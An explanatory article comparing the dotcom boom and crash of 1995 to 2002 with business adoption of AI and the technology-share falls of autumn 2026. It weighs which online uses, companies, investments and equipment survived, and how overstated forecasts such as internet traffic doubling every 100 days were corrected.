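# The dotcom boom and bust and the spread of AI in business: which uses survived and why

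## The internet boom, the crash, and AI in business today

The dotcom boom was a steep rise in the share prices of internet companies, and in investment in new ones, between 1995 and early 2000. It was strongest in the United States. A dotcom, named after the ".com" at the end of its web address, was a company founded in those years to do business mainly over the internet. After the boom, share prices fell for two and a half years, and many of the companies closed. People now routinely buy pet food, groceries and plane tickets online, often from companies that did not exist in 2000 or that began as ordinary shops. So a use of the internet, meaning a task it performs for a buyer, could last longer than the company that first sold it. Businesses are now buying artificial intelligence (AI) based on very large claims, and in the autumn of 2026 the shares of the companies behind it fell sharply.

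### How a company without profits pays its bills

A young company usually spends money before it earns any. If it has $60 million in the bank and loses $5 million a month, it will run out of money in a year unless it raises more. Banks seldom lend to such companies, because they have no profits to repay a loan and little property to seize. In the 1990s most of these companies' money came from venture capital and share offerings.

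Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in young companies not yet listed on a stock exchange. A fund raises money from pension schemes, universities and rich individuals, and its managers choose which companies to invest in, taking part-ownership of each in return. They normally pay in rounds a year or two apart, agreeing a new share price each time. They expect many companies to fail and hope that the gains from a few will cover the losses on the others.

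In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells its shares to the general public for the first time. Banks known as underwriters find the buyers and help to set the price, and from then on anyone can trade the shares on an exchange. The company gets cash, usually far more than a venture round would bring. The venture fund can sell its stake, pay back its own investors and raise another fund. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) explains that economists call this recycling, because the proceeds of IPOs go back into new startups. A company with no profit therefore depends on the IPO market years before it goes public. Its venture investors fund it because they expect to sell their shares later, and they lose that reason if the public stops buying new shares.

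### From Netscape to the low of October 2002

On 9 August 1995 Netscape, a sixteen-month-old company that made the most popular web browser, sold shares to the public. It had not yet made an annual profit. The shares went on sale at $28 and ended the day at $58.25. Founders and investors concluded that an internet company could go public while still very young and losing money.

American venture funds invested about $8 billion in 1995 and more than $100 billion in 2000. Goldfarb and colleagues found that the rise was most pronounced in the internet and other information technology. Part of the increase came from rising share prices, which made each investment larger even where the business had not changed. A fund that wants a fifth of a company pays $2 million when the company is worth $10 million and $10 million when it is worth $50 million.

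Some internet stocks reached extraordinary prices. Shares in TheGlobe.com, an online community that two Cornell students had started with $15,000, rose 606% on their first day in November 1998, according to *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith, 2025). (*Fortune* used generative AI to help draft that article, so its figures may contain errors.) Commerce One, which ran online marketplaces where companies bought supplies, reached a value of $21 billion with very little revenue. Goldfarb and colleagues also cite research from 2001 showing that a company could raise its share price by adding "dotcom" to its name.

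Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was raising interest rates. Smith puts its main rate at about 4.7% in early 1999 and 6.5% by May 2000. Higher rates let investors earn more from safe bonds, which makes distant, uncertain profits less attractive.

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares on the exchange where most American technology companies list, peaked on 10 March 2000. It reached 5,132 during the day, the figure Goldfarb and colleagues use, and closed at 5,048.62. The close, which is the figure to compare with other days' closes, was about five times the index's level on the day of Netscape's offering. That is a rise of about 400%, not the "more than 500%" that Goldfarb and colleagues report.

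The market for initial public offerings shrank over the following months. Nearly 480 companies had gone public in the United States in 1999, but only about 80 did so in 2001. Goldfarb and colleagues write that internet offerings "virtually ceased". Venture investment in internet companies also fell further than venture investment as a whole. Companies that had planned to fund themselves through another venture round or a public offering now had only the cash they already held.

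The failures were spread over more than a year. Boo.com, a clothing seller based in London, collapsed in May 2000. Pets.com, which sold pet supplies, closed that November, nine months after its share offering; Smith says it had spent $300 million. The toy seller eToys failed in March 2001, and the grocer Webvan in July. Telephone companies that had laid cable for the expected internet traffic also failed. The largest of them, WorldCom, did so in July 2002.

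The Nasdaq reached its lowest close on 9 October 2002, at 1,114.11, 78% below its closing peak, and touched 1,108 during the next day's trading. Some accounts stop at the 23 September close of 1,185. Goldfarb and colleagues put the loss of market value at $4.4 trillion, including $1 trillion at Silicon Valley's 150 largest companies. Much of that loss fell on shareholders of companies that survived, since nearly half the dotcoms in their sample lasted five years.

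### What companies buy from AI sellers

Most of what businesses now buy as AI is built on large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text so that they can write, answer questions and follow instructions. The most familiar product is the chat assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. An employee types a question or uploads a document, and the employer typically pays a monthly fee for each user.

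Software departments also buy coding agents. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the company's code, writes changes, runs tests and tries again when a test fails. The programmer checks the work along the way or at the end.

A company can also rent a model by the request. Its software sends text to the seller's computers and receives an answer, and the price depends on how much text is sent and received. A retailer might use this to draft replies to customers who want to return a purchase. The customers don't need to know which model wrote the draft, and the retailer may be able to switch to another model.

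Model providers train models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Application companies sell finished products built on a model, which they often rent from a model provider. Examples include research tools for lawyers and systems that answer a shop's telephone. Businesses can also download an "open-weight" model and run it on computers they choose. Amazon unveiled one, Ergo, shortly before Xinhua published *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

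Training a model takes a great deal of computing power before the first sale, and running it to produce an answer, known as inference, takes computing power every time. Companies therefore have to build data centres, the warehouses of computers that do this work, before customers pay. Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that build data centres and rent them out, do much of this building. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, lists Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle among the big spenders, along with younger firms such as CoreWeave that also rent out computing power. They are spending hundreds of billions of dollars in total on chips, land and energy.

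*The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) describes how the hyperscalers first paid for this with profits from their older businesses and now increasingly borrow. Some of the money also comes from Nvidia, the main supplier, which makes the leading AI chips. Nvidia owns shares in AI companies, including Anthropic, and lends to them, and they buy its chips. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) calls this arrangement circular. The model providers raise money from private investors, much as the dotcoms did, and in November 2026 Anthropic turned to public investors as well.

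### The share price falls of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite and the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, both set records on 6 October 2026. Technology shares then fell, and the losses deepened at the end of the month, when investors reacted badly to results from the chipmaker Intel. By the close on 2 November the Nasdaq Composite was 8.8% below its peak. The Nasdaq-100, which covers many of the exchange's largest companies, was down 10.4%, according to MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026). A correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent high. Steve Sosnick, a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, told MarketWatch that people had assumed "all money spent on artificial intelligence was well spent" and were now asking whether the borrowing for data centres would be repaid.

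The midterm elections followed on 3 November. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to restrict data centres. Shares rose the next day but fell on 5 November, when the Nasdaq was down 5.2% by the middle of trading. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, estimated that at least a tenth of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States would now not go ahead, Oreskovic reported. Ives still expected the big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion on building and equipment in 2027.

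NPR noted that the Federal Reserve had also raised its interest rate in September, for the first time in more than three years. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive for companies that still have data centres to build. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned in November amid a personal scandal that raised questions of national security. Nvidia later reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, but its shares kept falling.

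Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in the middle of this, on 19 November. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, a total of $81.3 billion, which made it the largest initial public offering in history, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The rocket company SpaceX had set the previous record, about $75 billion, five months earlier. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion. They fell during the afternoon and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, for a value of about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

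Some press reports give larger totals for the offering. The underwriters used their full option to take extra shares, which brought the sum to about $93.5 billion, including shares sold by existing holders, whose proceeds do not go to the company. Anthropic placed about another $26 billion privately with investors including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. Both figures come from *英伟达暴泻14%，Anthropic跌8.5%* by 楚楚 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

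The next day, Friday 20 November, had the autumn's worst fall up to then. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.3% and closed at 22,617.73, below where it had started the year. Anthropic fell 8.5% to $88.91 (AsiaOne, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year*, 2026), still a little above its offer price. Nvidia fell 14% after reports that the American securities regulator was examining its accounts. That left it more than 40% below its October peak (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens*, 2026).

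The Nasdaq Composite fell 10% over the whole week. NPR called this its worst week since March 2020. Xinhua called it the worst since April 2025, when the index fell by almost exactly as much after President Trump announced new tariffs. According to Croucher, companies listed on the exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value during the week. That is close to the total dollar loss in the crash of 2000 to 2002, but the market was far larger this time.

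Prices then partly recovered. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, and the company's shares jumped. By Friday the Nasdaq Composite was up almost 7% for the week, at 24,129.50, but was still heading for its worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). On 1 December it closed at 24,800.05.

Three days later it was falling again, after news that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. On 4 December Nvidia lost 7.8% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4% to 24,186.78, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The losses were narrow, with more S&P 500 stocks up than down an hour before the close, according to Associated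 Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The Nasdaq ended the week about 7% above its 20 November close but below its October record.

Whether share prices keep falling or recover will not settle which uses of AI last. A share price reflects investors' guess at one company's future profits, and customers can keep using a technology after that company's shareholders have lost their money. The Nasdaq did not close above its March 2000 level until April 2015, but Americans kept buying more online throughout those fifteen years.

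## What it means to say that something survived

Pets.com is the usual example of a dotcom that failed, yet Americans now buy billions of dollars' worth of pet food online every year. At least four parts of a dotcom venture could survive or fail separately. The use survives as long as buyers still have the task done online, by any provider. The company survives as long as it trades, even under a new owner. The investors' money survives if they get back at least what they put in. The equipment, such as warehouses, cables and computers, survives as long as somebody runs it.

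### Cases in which one outlasted the others

Selling pet food online survived the bust, but nearly a quarter of a century passed between the launch of Pets.com and the first annual profit at its best-known successor, Chewy. Pets.com began selling in late 1998 and announced its closure two years later, when the shares it had sold to the public at $11 in February 2000 were trading at 19 cents. PetSmart, a chain of pet shops, bought the web address. People could still order dog food online elsewhere, though for years no specialist became large. In 2011 Ryan Cohen and Michael Day started Chewy, a Florida company that sold much the same heavy bags of food by post. PetSmart bought Chewy for about $3.35 billion in 2017 and listed it on the stock market in 2019. Chewy made its first annual profit in its 2022 financial year, on sales of about $10 billion.

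Amazon and online retailing both survived the bust, but many Amazon shareholders lost money. The company's shares fell 94%, from a closing peak of $106.69 on 10 December 1999 to $5.97 on 28 September 2001, and did not close above that peak until October 2009. Over those ten years Amazon's annual sales grew from $1.6 billion to more than $24 billion. An investor who bought at the peak and waited for the recovery got the same number of dollars back, but they were worth about a fifth less after inflation. Someone who bought at the public offering in May 1997 still had about four times the original stake at the 2001 low. Whether investors' money survived therefore depends on when each of them bought and sold.

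Other companies that stayed open lost their shareholders even larger sums. By November 2000 the web portal Yahoo had lost $102 billion of market value and America Online (AOL) $92 billion, according to CNN Money's *The $1.7 trillion dot.com lesson* (2000). A portal was a home page that gathered news, email, search and links in one place, and millions of people went on using both companies' portals. Caslon, an Australian research consultancy, summarises the history of the British auction site QXL Ricardo. The market valued it at £2 billion in April 2000, £62 million eight months later and less than £30 million in 2005. In December 2007 the South African media group Naspers bought the company, by then renamed Tradus, for £946 million. Its share price at the end of 2000 was a poor guide to whether it would survive.

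Investors can also do well from a company that disappears. In 1999 Yahoo bought Broadcast.com, which played radio and video over the internet, for $5.7 billion of Yahoo shares. It had shut the service down by the end of 2002. Broadcast.com's owners became rich if they sold their Yahoo shares quickly. Streaming returned a few years later through other companies, when more homes had fast connections.

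A company may also drop the use it began with. PayPal's early product let people beam money between two Palm Pilots, a type of pocket computer. Few people wanted that, and PayPal gave it up. The company grew by letting buyers on the auction site eBay pay sellers by email.

Equipment could outlast the company that owned it. Exodus Communications, which ran data centres where dotcoms kept their web servers, went bankrupt in September 2001. The British telephone company Cable & Wireless bought most of the data centres, failed to make money from them and put its American business into bankruptcy. A third company, Savvis, took them over in 2004. Much of the fibre-optic cable that bankrupt telephone companies had laid also later carried traffic for new owners. More specialised equipment did worse. The grocer Webvan's automated warehouses were designed for more orders than it ever received, and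 nobody kept them running as a grocery network, although online grocery shopping later grew.

### Ten uses that companies promoted in 1999

Profits in 1999 were a poor guide to which uses would last. The 200 largest dotcoms together lost $6.2 billion that year on sales of $21 billion, or about 30 cents per dollar of sales, according to CFA Institute's *venture capital lessons from the dot com days* (2024). A few were already profitable, and some of those with the largest losses were working on uses that later became profitable.

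The table below lists ten of the main uses. The last column gives approximately when a leading company first made money from the use, often long before most of its competitors did. The dates for Amazon and the New York grocer FreshDirect come from *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, an article by Tim Laseter, David Kirsch and Brent Goldfarb in strategy+business.

| Use in 1999 | Did the use last? | What became of early companies | Roughly when it made money |
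|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Yes | Amazon lasted; eToys failed in 2001 | 2003, Amazon's first full year of profit |
| Auctions | Yes, though most sales on eBay now have a fixed price | eBay lasted; QXL lasted under other names | Before 1998 at eBay |
| Search advertising | Yes | Google lasted; Yahoo bought GoTo.com, by then called Overture, in 2003 | About 2001 |
| Travel booking | Yes | Expedia and Priceline (now Booking Holdings) lasted | 2002 to 2003 |
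| Share dealing | Yes | Charles Schwab, an older broker, lasted; E*Trade traded alone until Morgan Stanley bought it in 2020 | Late 1990s |
| Grocery delivery | Yes, after a gap of years in many cities | Webvan failed in 2001; Peapod carried on inside the supermarket group Ahold | About 2006 at FreshDirect, later at many others |
| Trading exchanges between businesses | In part | Alibaba lasted; Commerce One went bankrupt in 2004; SAP bought Ariba in 2012 | About 2002 at Alibaba |
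| Portals | Much reduced | Yahoo and AOL lasted, far smaller; Excite@Home went bankrupt in 2001 | Late 1990s at Yahoo, which made a loss again in 2001 |
| Free internet access, paid for by advertising | No | NetZero lasted by charging its users | Never, in the free form |
| Online currencies | No | Flooz and Beenz closed in 2001 | Never |

Counting the exchanges, seven of the ten lasted in a form a customer of 1999 would recognise. Portals are a doubtful case. Yahoo's home page still has a large audience, but most people now go straight to a search engine or an app, and few investors would pay as much for a portal as they did in 1999.

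Some of these verdicts depend on how broadly we define the use. Flooz sold a private currency that people gave as gifts, and Beenz gave one away as a reward for visiting websites. Both were meant for spending in online shops, but shoppers were content with their credit cards. The use failed if we define it as "a private currency for online shops" but succeeded enormously if we define it as "paying online", and a reader who counts bitcoin as an online currency might want a third verdict. A use defined broadly enough will almost always count as surviving, because something later will fit the definition. The fairer test is the one a buyer of the time would have applied, which is whether anybody still pays for, or regularly uses, roughly what the company was offering.

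The table also overstates the survival rate, because it lists only the main uses, the ones that people still remember. Dotcoms tried to sell many smaller things, such as scent transmitted to a device beside the computer, and a list that included all of them would show a lower rate. Nobody has a complete list of the uses that companies proposed in 1999, so "most uses survived" is a reasonable claim only about the prominent ones.

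### Online retail's share of sales, 2000 to 2026

Retail has the best continuous record of any use. The US Census Bureau has measured online sales every quarter since the end of 1999. The figures below, except those for the last two quarters, come from *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026) on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They are adjusted for seasonal patterns such as Christmas shopping.

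| Quarter | Online share of US retail sales |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2000 | 0.8% |
| Fourth quarter of 2002 | 1.5% |
| First quarter of 2005 | 2.3% |
| First quarter of 2010 | 4.2% |
| First quarter of 2015 | 6.9% |
| First quarter of 2020 | 11.9% |
| Second quarter of 2020 | 16.3% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | 14.2% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 16.0% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 17.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly 18% |

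The crash barely shows in this series. The share was flat for a few quarters in 2000 and 2001, but by the market's low in October 2002 it was almost twice its level at the start of 2000. Its first quarterly fall came in the summer of 2020, when shops were reopening after the first pandemic closures. But growth was slow. The share took three years to double from 0.8%, four more to double again, and about seven more to double a third time.

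The second-quarter 2026 figure is from the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026), which put online sales at $340.2 billion that quarter. For the third quarter, PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) reports that online sales were up 10.4% from a year earlier, while all retail sales were up 5.6%. The Census Bureau revised its estimates between those two releases, so part of the rise from 17.1% to nearly 18% may come from the revision.

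These percentages understate how much of the 1999 vision came true. The Census Bureau's definition of retail excludes online travel services, financial brokers and ticket agencies. Travel booking and share dealing were two of the clearest successes in the table of uses. Since April 2025 the series has also excluded businesses with no paid employees, which removes many people who sell from home through sites such as eBay. But total retail sales include cars and petrol, which people rarely order for delivery.

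The series measures the use, buying online, regardless of which company makes the sale. If a customer orders a kettle from Walmart's website, the sale counts as online, just as it would at Amazon. The series would keep rising even if a dotcom lost all its customers to the website of an old chain of shops.

### How many of the companies lasted

Counting companies is harder, because the ones that closed early left few traces. David Kirsch, a business historian at the University of Maryland, collected what remained of their business plans, and Goldfarb and colleagues used part of that archive to measure how long the companies stayed in business. Their sample began as 1,142 proposals that founders sent to one venture capital fund between 1998 and 2002. The researchers removed the businesses that did not depend on the internet for revenue, which left 1,003. They then removed 205 that never had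 a website offering anything for sale, and ten more because of missing data.

They tracked the remaining 788 through 2004 using archived web pages and press reports. A company counted as a survivor if it still offered the service described in its proposal, or if a company that had bought it did. This test requires both the organisation and its original use to continue.

By that test, 48% survived. Because the companies had started in different years, the researchers also estimated survival by age and found that 47% were gone after five years. *Research Sheds New Light on Dot-com Bust* (2006), the Robert H. Smith School of Business's announcement of the study, gives 48% as the five-year survival rate. About half survived by either measure.

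The survival rate changes a good deal with the counting rules. Of the survivors, 57 had been bought by other companies. Studies of factories treat a purchase as an exit, which here would lower survival to about 40%. Counting the 205 businesses that never launched as failures too would lower it to about 32%. There is also an error in the other direction, because the researchers counted 63 companies as closed when they could view neither the current website nor the stored copies. The claim that most dotcoms failed is defensible if it includes plans that never became businesses, but among companies that opened, the chance of survival was closer to even.

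The dotcoms' survival rate of half is lower than that of new American manufacturers, about two-thirds of which last five years. Goldfarb and colleagues think it is better to compare dotcoms with other industries in their early years, using the annual exit rate, the share of operating companies that close in a year. This rate averaged 14% among dotcoms that had lasted through 1999. For carmakers, it was 15% a year from 1900 to 1909 and 21% a year in 1910 and 1911, when many closed at once. About 10% of tyre makers closed each year before 1921, and 30% closed in 1921. The exit rate was 15% a year for television makers in the early 1950s and about 6% for penicillin makers.

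The dotcoms compare less well with a broader set of industries than with those four. Agarwal and Gort (1996), in *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms*, followed the makers of 25 new products from each product's first sale until 1991. On average, 8% of them left the market each year. Even in the stage when more companies were leaving than arriving, only 11% did. At 8% a year, about two-thirds of a group would remain after five years, compared with fewer than half at 14%.

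Differences in method may explain some of this gap. Agarwal and Gort worked from a trade directory, where a manufacturer could stay listed while it sold off its remaining stock. The dotcom researchers tended to date closures early, for example by treating a website that had stopped changing as dead from its last update. Their sample also had no companies founded after 2002, and they calculate that leaving out late arrivals would at least double the measured exit rate for television makers. The safest reading is that dotcoms closed about as often as early carmakers did, and more often than makers of new products in general. Independent restaurants closed even more often, with only 39% surviving three years in the late 1990s, according to strategy+business.

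### Whether one fund's files are representative

The sample comes from proposals sent to a single fund, which is an unusual source. The fund managed $75 million, worked in the north-east of the United States and had ties to a large internet portal, so it presumably attracted founders who thought a portal could help them. The sample's great advantage over lists of famous dotcoms is that the fund received the proposals before anyone knew what would happen to the companies. Only 14% of them ever got venture capital from any investor, and 59% had no recorded outside investment.

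The researchers tested the sample by comparing the companies in it that other venture funds had backed with venture-backed companies across the country. The two groups were mostly alike in the number of funding rounds and the total money raised. Some evidence suggests that the internet startups in the sample were weaker than average, which would make the true survival rate a little higher than 48%.

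That test is reassuring about the venture-backed minority. It provides little evidence about the rest of the sample, because there is no national list of dotcoms that raised no money. The sample also leaves out founders who never wrote to a venture fund, such as a shop owner who built a website from savings. Their survival rate could have been higher or lower. They had less money to lose and fewer people pressing them to close.

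VentureOne, a research firm that tracked companies backed by venture funds, provides a partial check. Datamation reported that VentureOne found after the crash that 22% of the 1,842 companies first financed in 1999 had gone out of business, compared with an average of 15% for those financed over the previous seven years. The count includes companies outside the internet industry, and VentureOne made it while many of the companies still had cash, so it doesn't confirm the 48%. But it does make it unlikely that nearly all the companies missing from the one fund's files failed.

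A second count covered online marketplaces for trade between businesses across the whole market. Laseter and his co-authors report in strategy+business that 55% of nearly 2,000 such dotcoms were still active at least two years after the market's low. People they asked informally usually guessed that about 90% of all dotcoms had failed. The survival rate is surprising because these marketplaces were among the worst disappointments for investors. The article shares two authors with the study of the 788 companies, but the marketplace data come from separate research by Laseter and others.

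"Active" and "surviving" are modest standards, however. Of the 376 survivors in Goldfarb and colleagues' sample, only 61 had websites among the 100,000 most visited. Many of the others were probably small businesses that paid a few salaries. This may explain much of the gap between the guess that 90% failed and the count of about half, because people remember companies that advertised heavily and then vanished but never hear of the small ones that carry on.

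### What investors got back

A company can survive at that size and still be a terrible investment. Goldfarb and colleagues looked at the 138 companies in their sample that had each raised at least $3 million, for a total of $2.92 billion. By the end, 69 had closed, 17 had been sold or had otherwise paid out to investors, and 52 were still private and had paid out nothing. For the 86 with a known result, the researchers calculated a return of about −44.5% a year, using assumptions that favoured the investors. If the other 52 had each paid out as much as the average for the successful 17, the return on the whole group would have been about 11% a year, which the researchers consider optimistic.

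A wider study, Hendershott's *Net value* (2004), examined more than 435 venture-backed dotcoms and found much better results. According to Goldfarb and colleagues' summary, a dollar of venture money put into dotcoms between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001, well after the crash had begun. Nearly all of the gain came from investments made from 1995 to 1997 in a handful of companies.

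Suppose, for example, that funds invest $100. The $10 that goes early into three companies grows to $140, and the other $90 shrinks to $40. The funds end up with $180 even though most of their investments lost money. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. The fund whose files Goldfarb and colleagues used was set up in 1999, so their sample mostly missed the years that produced Hendershott's gains.

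The $1.80 figure also has limits. It values shares at December 2001 prices, and the Nasdaq Composite fell another 43% to its low in October 2002. It also applies to venture funds, which bought before the public could. People who bought the same companies' shares on the stock exchange in early 2000 were often buying from those funds, at a price that included the funds' profit.

Ouyang, Yu and Jagannathan (2020), in *Life Cycle Cash Flows of Ventures*, found a similar change over time in a broader set of young companies. Each dollar of first-round funding created value on average, but less after 1999. They attribute this to a 1996 law that increased the supply of money to private companies, and so increased competition for good investments. On either explanation, the timing of the investment mattered at least as much as the choice of technology.

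### The same four tests for an AI product

For example, an application company might sell dental practices a system that answers the telephone. It would rent the model from a model provider, and the model would run in a hyperscaler's data centre.

The use survives if, in five years, software is still answering the dental practices' calls and booking their patients, even if they buy it from a different company. If telephone companies start to include the service free with every business line, the use has succeeded and the original product has probably failed. As with online currencies, the description has to be narrow enough that a claim of survival could prove false. "AI in dentistry" is too broad because it will survive almost whatever happens. A better description is "software that handles most calls without a receptionist, at a price that covers the cost of running it", since that might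 not survive.

Survival has to be judged separately for at least three companies, the seller, the model provider and the hyperscaler. Acquisitions are harder to classify, because the buyer may keep the product or may only want the staff. Inflection, which made a chat assistant called Pi, is an early AI example. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its employees and agreed to pay about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection's investors reportedly got back somewhat more than they had put in. The company stayed open but switched to selling AI to businesses. A survey that recorded only whether Inflection still existed would count it as a survivor and miss nearly all of these changes.

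Whether investors gained or lost depends on which investors and which date are meant, as it did with Amazon. People who bought Anthropic's shares at the offer price in November 2026 were still ahead at the next day's close. People who bought when trading opened had lost a fifth of their money by then, though customers were using the same models on both days.

Data centres and chips survive as long as somebody finds them worth running. A trained model also counts as equipment, since a company builds it once at great expense and then uses it many times. Whether customers can keep using a model after its maker closes depends on the terms of release, a concern few dotcoms faced. Customers of an open-weight model can keep running their copies, but customers of a closed model lose it unless a new owner keeps it available. If none does, the dental practices' phones go unanswered until the application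 company connects another model.

"Most dotcoms failed" usually refers to companies or their shareholders, while "the internet won" refers to uses. Both can be true if customers find another supplier when theirs closes. A family whose usual online toy shop went bankrupt in 2001 could order the next year's presents from Amazon or a chain store's website. By the end of 2004, about half of the 788 dotcoms in the sample were gone, but the online share of American retail spending had risen from 0.8% to 2.2%.

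## Claims about the internet that proved too large, and how they were corrected

People who predicted that online shopping would grow were right, and it kept growing through the crash. But many of their claims were too large, in one of four ways. A claim can overstate an amount, such as how fast internet traffic was growing, or set too early a date. It can be wrong about who will profit, if a technology spreads but the money goes to other companies or stays with customers. It can also exaggerate what the technology will replace, if people keep using the old thing alongside the new one.

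### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s executives, officials and journalists often repeated the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, which would mean more than twelvefold growth each year. Andrew Odlyzko, then a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratories, and his colleague Kerry Coffman checked the claim. Odlyzko reported in *Internet growth* that traffic on the main American networks had only about doubled each year since early 1997.

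Simple arithmetic cast doubt on another common version of the claim, that traffic doubled every three months, or grew sixteenfold a year. At the end of 1994, when the US government still funded the main network and published careful measurements, the network carried about 15 terabytes a month. Sixteenfold annual growth would have multiplied that by almost 17 million by the end of 2000. Odlyzko calculated that each of 500 million users, a generous estimate, would then have been receiving 1.5 million bits per second day and night. Most users had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day. Traffic had actually grown between 1,000 and 2,000 times.

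Part of the error arose in retelling, as a claim about the capacity of one company's network became a claim about how much data everybody was sending. An April 1998 paper from the US Department of Commerce credited the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest network companies, according to Odlyzko (2010) in *off-topic*, a discussion on a mailing list for network engineers. But Odlyzko found that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about how much data their own network could carry.

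The claim had also been true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic doubled every three or four months. Equipment makers could not keep up, so network companies were still adding capacity rapidly in 1997 and 1998, after traffic growth had slowed. Engineers at small, new companies had seen their own traffic grow rapidly, in one case a thousandfold in two years, and tended to believe that traffic across the whole internet was growing just as fast.

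Experienced engineers at the large networks knew by the late 1990s that the claim about traffic growth was wrong, but they said little in public. Some told Odlyzko that they did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. The claim was also useful inside their companies, because nobody examined expansion plans closely when traffic was thought to be exploding. AT&T's internet service told customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, while AT&T's researchers published an estimate of twofold. Odlyzko met the service's managers at the end of 2000 and persuaded them to stop. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the lower estimate meant that the company was rapidly gaining market share. Many at the meeting seemed disappointed, partly because a story about losing share had helped them get money from head office.

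Outsiders could not easily check the claim because network companies would not release their traffic figures. The true growth rate took five years to emerge, according to *what happened instead of measurement*, a set of notes by the internet measurement group CAIDA. Odlyzko therefore relied partly on circumstantial evidence, and his estimate of "doubling" covers growth of 70% to 150% a year. RHK, a telecommunications consultancy, put growth at about 200%. One of the few complete records came from a Swiss academic network, whose traffic from the United States grew 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001. All these figures are far below the 700% to 1,500% that the popular claim implied, though even 100% a year was much faster than growth in telephone calls.

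*Business Week* was still printing the claim in October 2000, as Odlyzko noted in *Internet traffic growth*, and a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator included it in a book that year.

### Errors about timing, profit and replacement

Forecasts of online trade between businesses were mainly wrong about timing. In early 2000 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies worldwide would buy $7.29 trillion of goods and services from each other over the internet in 2004. Forrester, another research firm, predicted $2.7 trillion for the United States alone. The US Census Bureau later estimated that American online trade between businesses in 2004 was about $1.8 trillion, a third below Forrester's forecast.

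The real shortfall was larger, because the forecasters counted only trade over the internet. The Census Bureau also counted orders sent over private computer networks, which large manufacturers and their suppliers had used since long before the web, and these orders made up much of its total. On that broader definition, American trade reached about $2.7 trillion in 2006, two years later than forecast. Trade over the internet alone must have taken longer to reach that level, but the Census figures don't show how much longer. Gartner's forecast can't be tested against them, since it covered the whole world.

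Odlyzko thought that most new products and services still took about a decade to become widespread, online or offline, with the web as an exception. A founder who believed that the internet had sped up everything would have planned for a much shorter wait. A delay of a few years matters a great deal to a company with one year's cash, even though it makes little difference to whether people eventually adopt what the company was selling.

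The traffic claim also led to a mistake about profit. James Crowe, head of Level 3, which sold capacity on fibre-optic cables, told financial analysts in late 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre could not possibly keep up. A shortage would have let carriers charge high prices. But capacity was growing too, and on the Swiss network's link to the United States it grew 165% a year, nearly twice as fast as traffic. When capacity grows faster than traffic, prices tend to fall and users get faster connections for their money. Level 3's shares lost more than 95% of their value, and traffic kept growing for years afterwards.

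The institutions that the internet was expected to replace were often ones people disliked paying for. In 1997 the management writer Peter Drucker told *Forbes* that big university campuses would be relics within thirty years, because lectures delivered at a distance cost so much less. Twenty-five years later, in 2022, about half of American students were taking at least one course online, but only about a quarter were studying entirely online. Drucker was right that distance teaching would spread, but most universities added it to their existing teaching, and students kept paying for the campus.

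### How the claims entered share prices

Some investors needed little evidence to bid up a company's shares. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau examined 95 companies that changed to internet-related names, such as ones ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares rose about 74% more than expected. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet, and it did not fade in the following weeks.

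After the crash, Cooper, Rau and other colleagues studied companies that removed "dotcom" from their names. These companies' shares also rose, by about 64% more than expected over the sixty days around the announcement. Managers may time a name change to coincide with other good news, so the name may not explain all of either gain. But it is hard to find a business reason why both adding and removing the word would make a company so much more valuable.

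Many dotcoms had no profits to value, so analysts counted website visitors instead. Trueman, Wong and Zhang compared the share prices of about sixty internet companies with their accounts and traffic in 1998 and 1999. Traffic was a better guide to price than net profit, which explained almost nothing. Gross profit, which is sales minus the direct cost of what was sold, helped explain price, and the numbers of visitors and pages viewed explained some of what was left.

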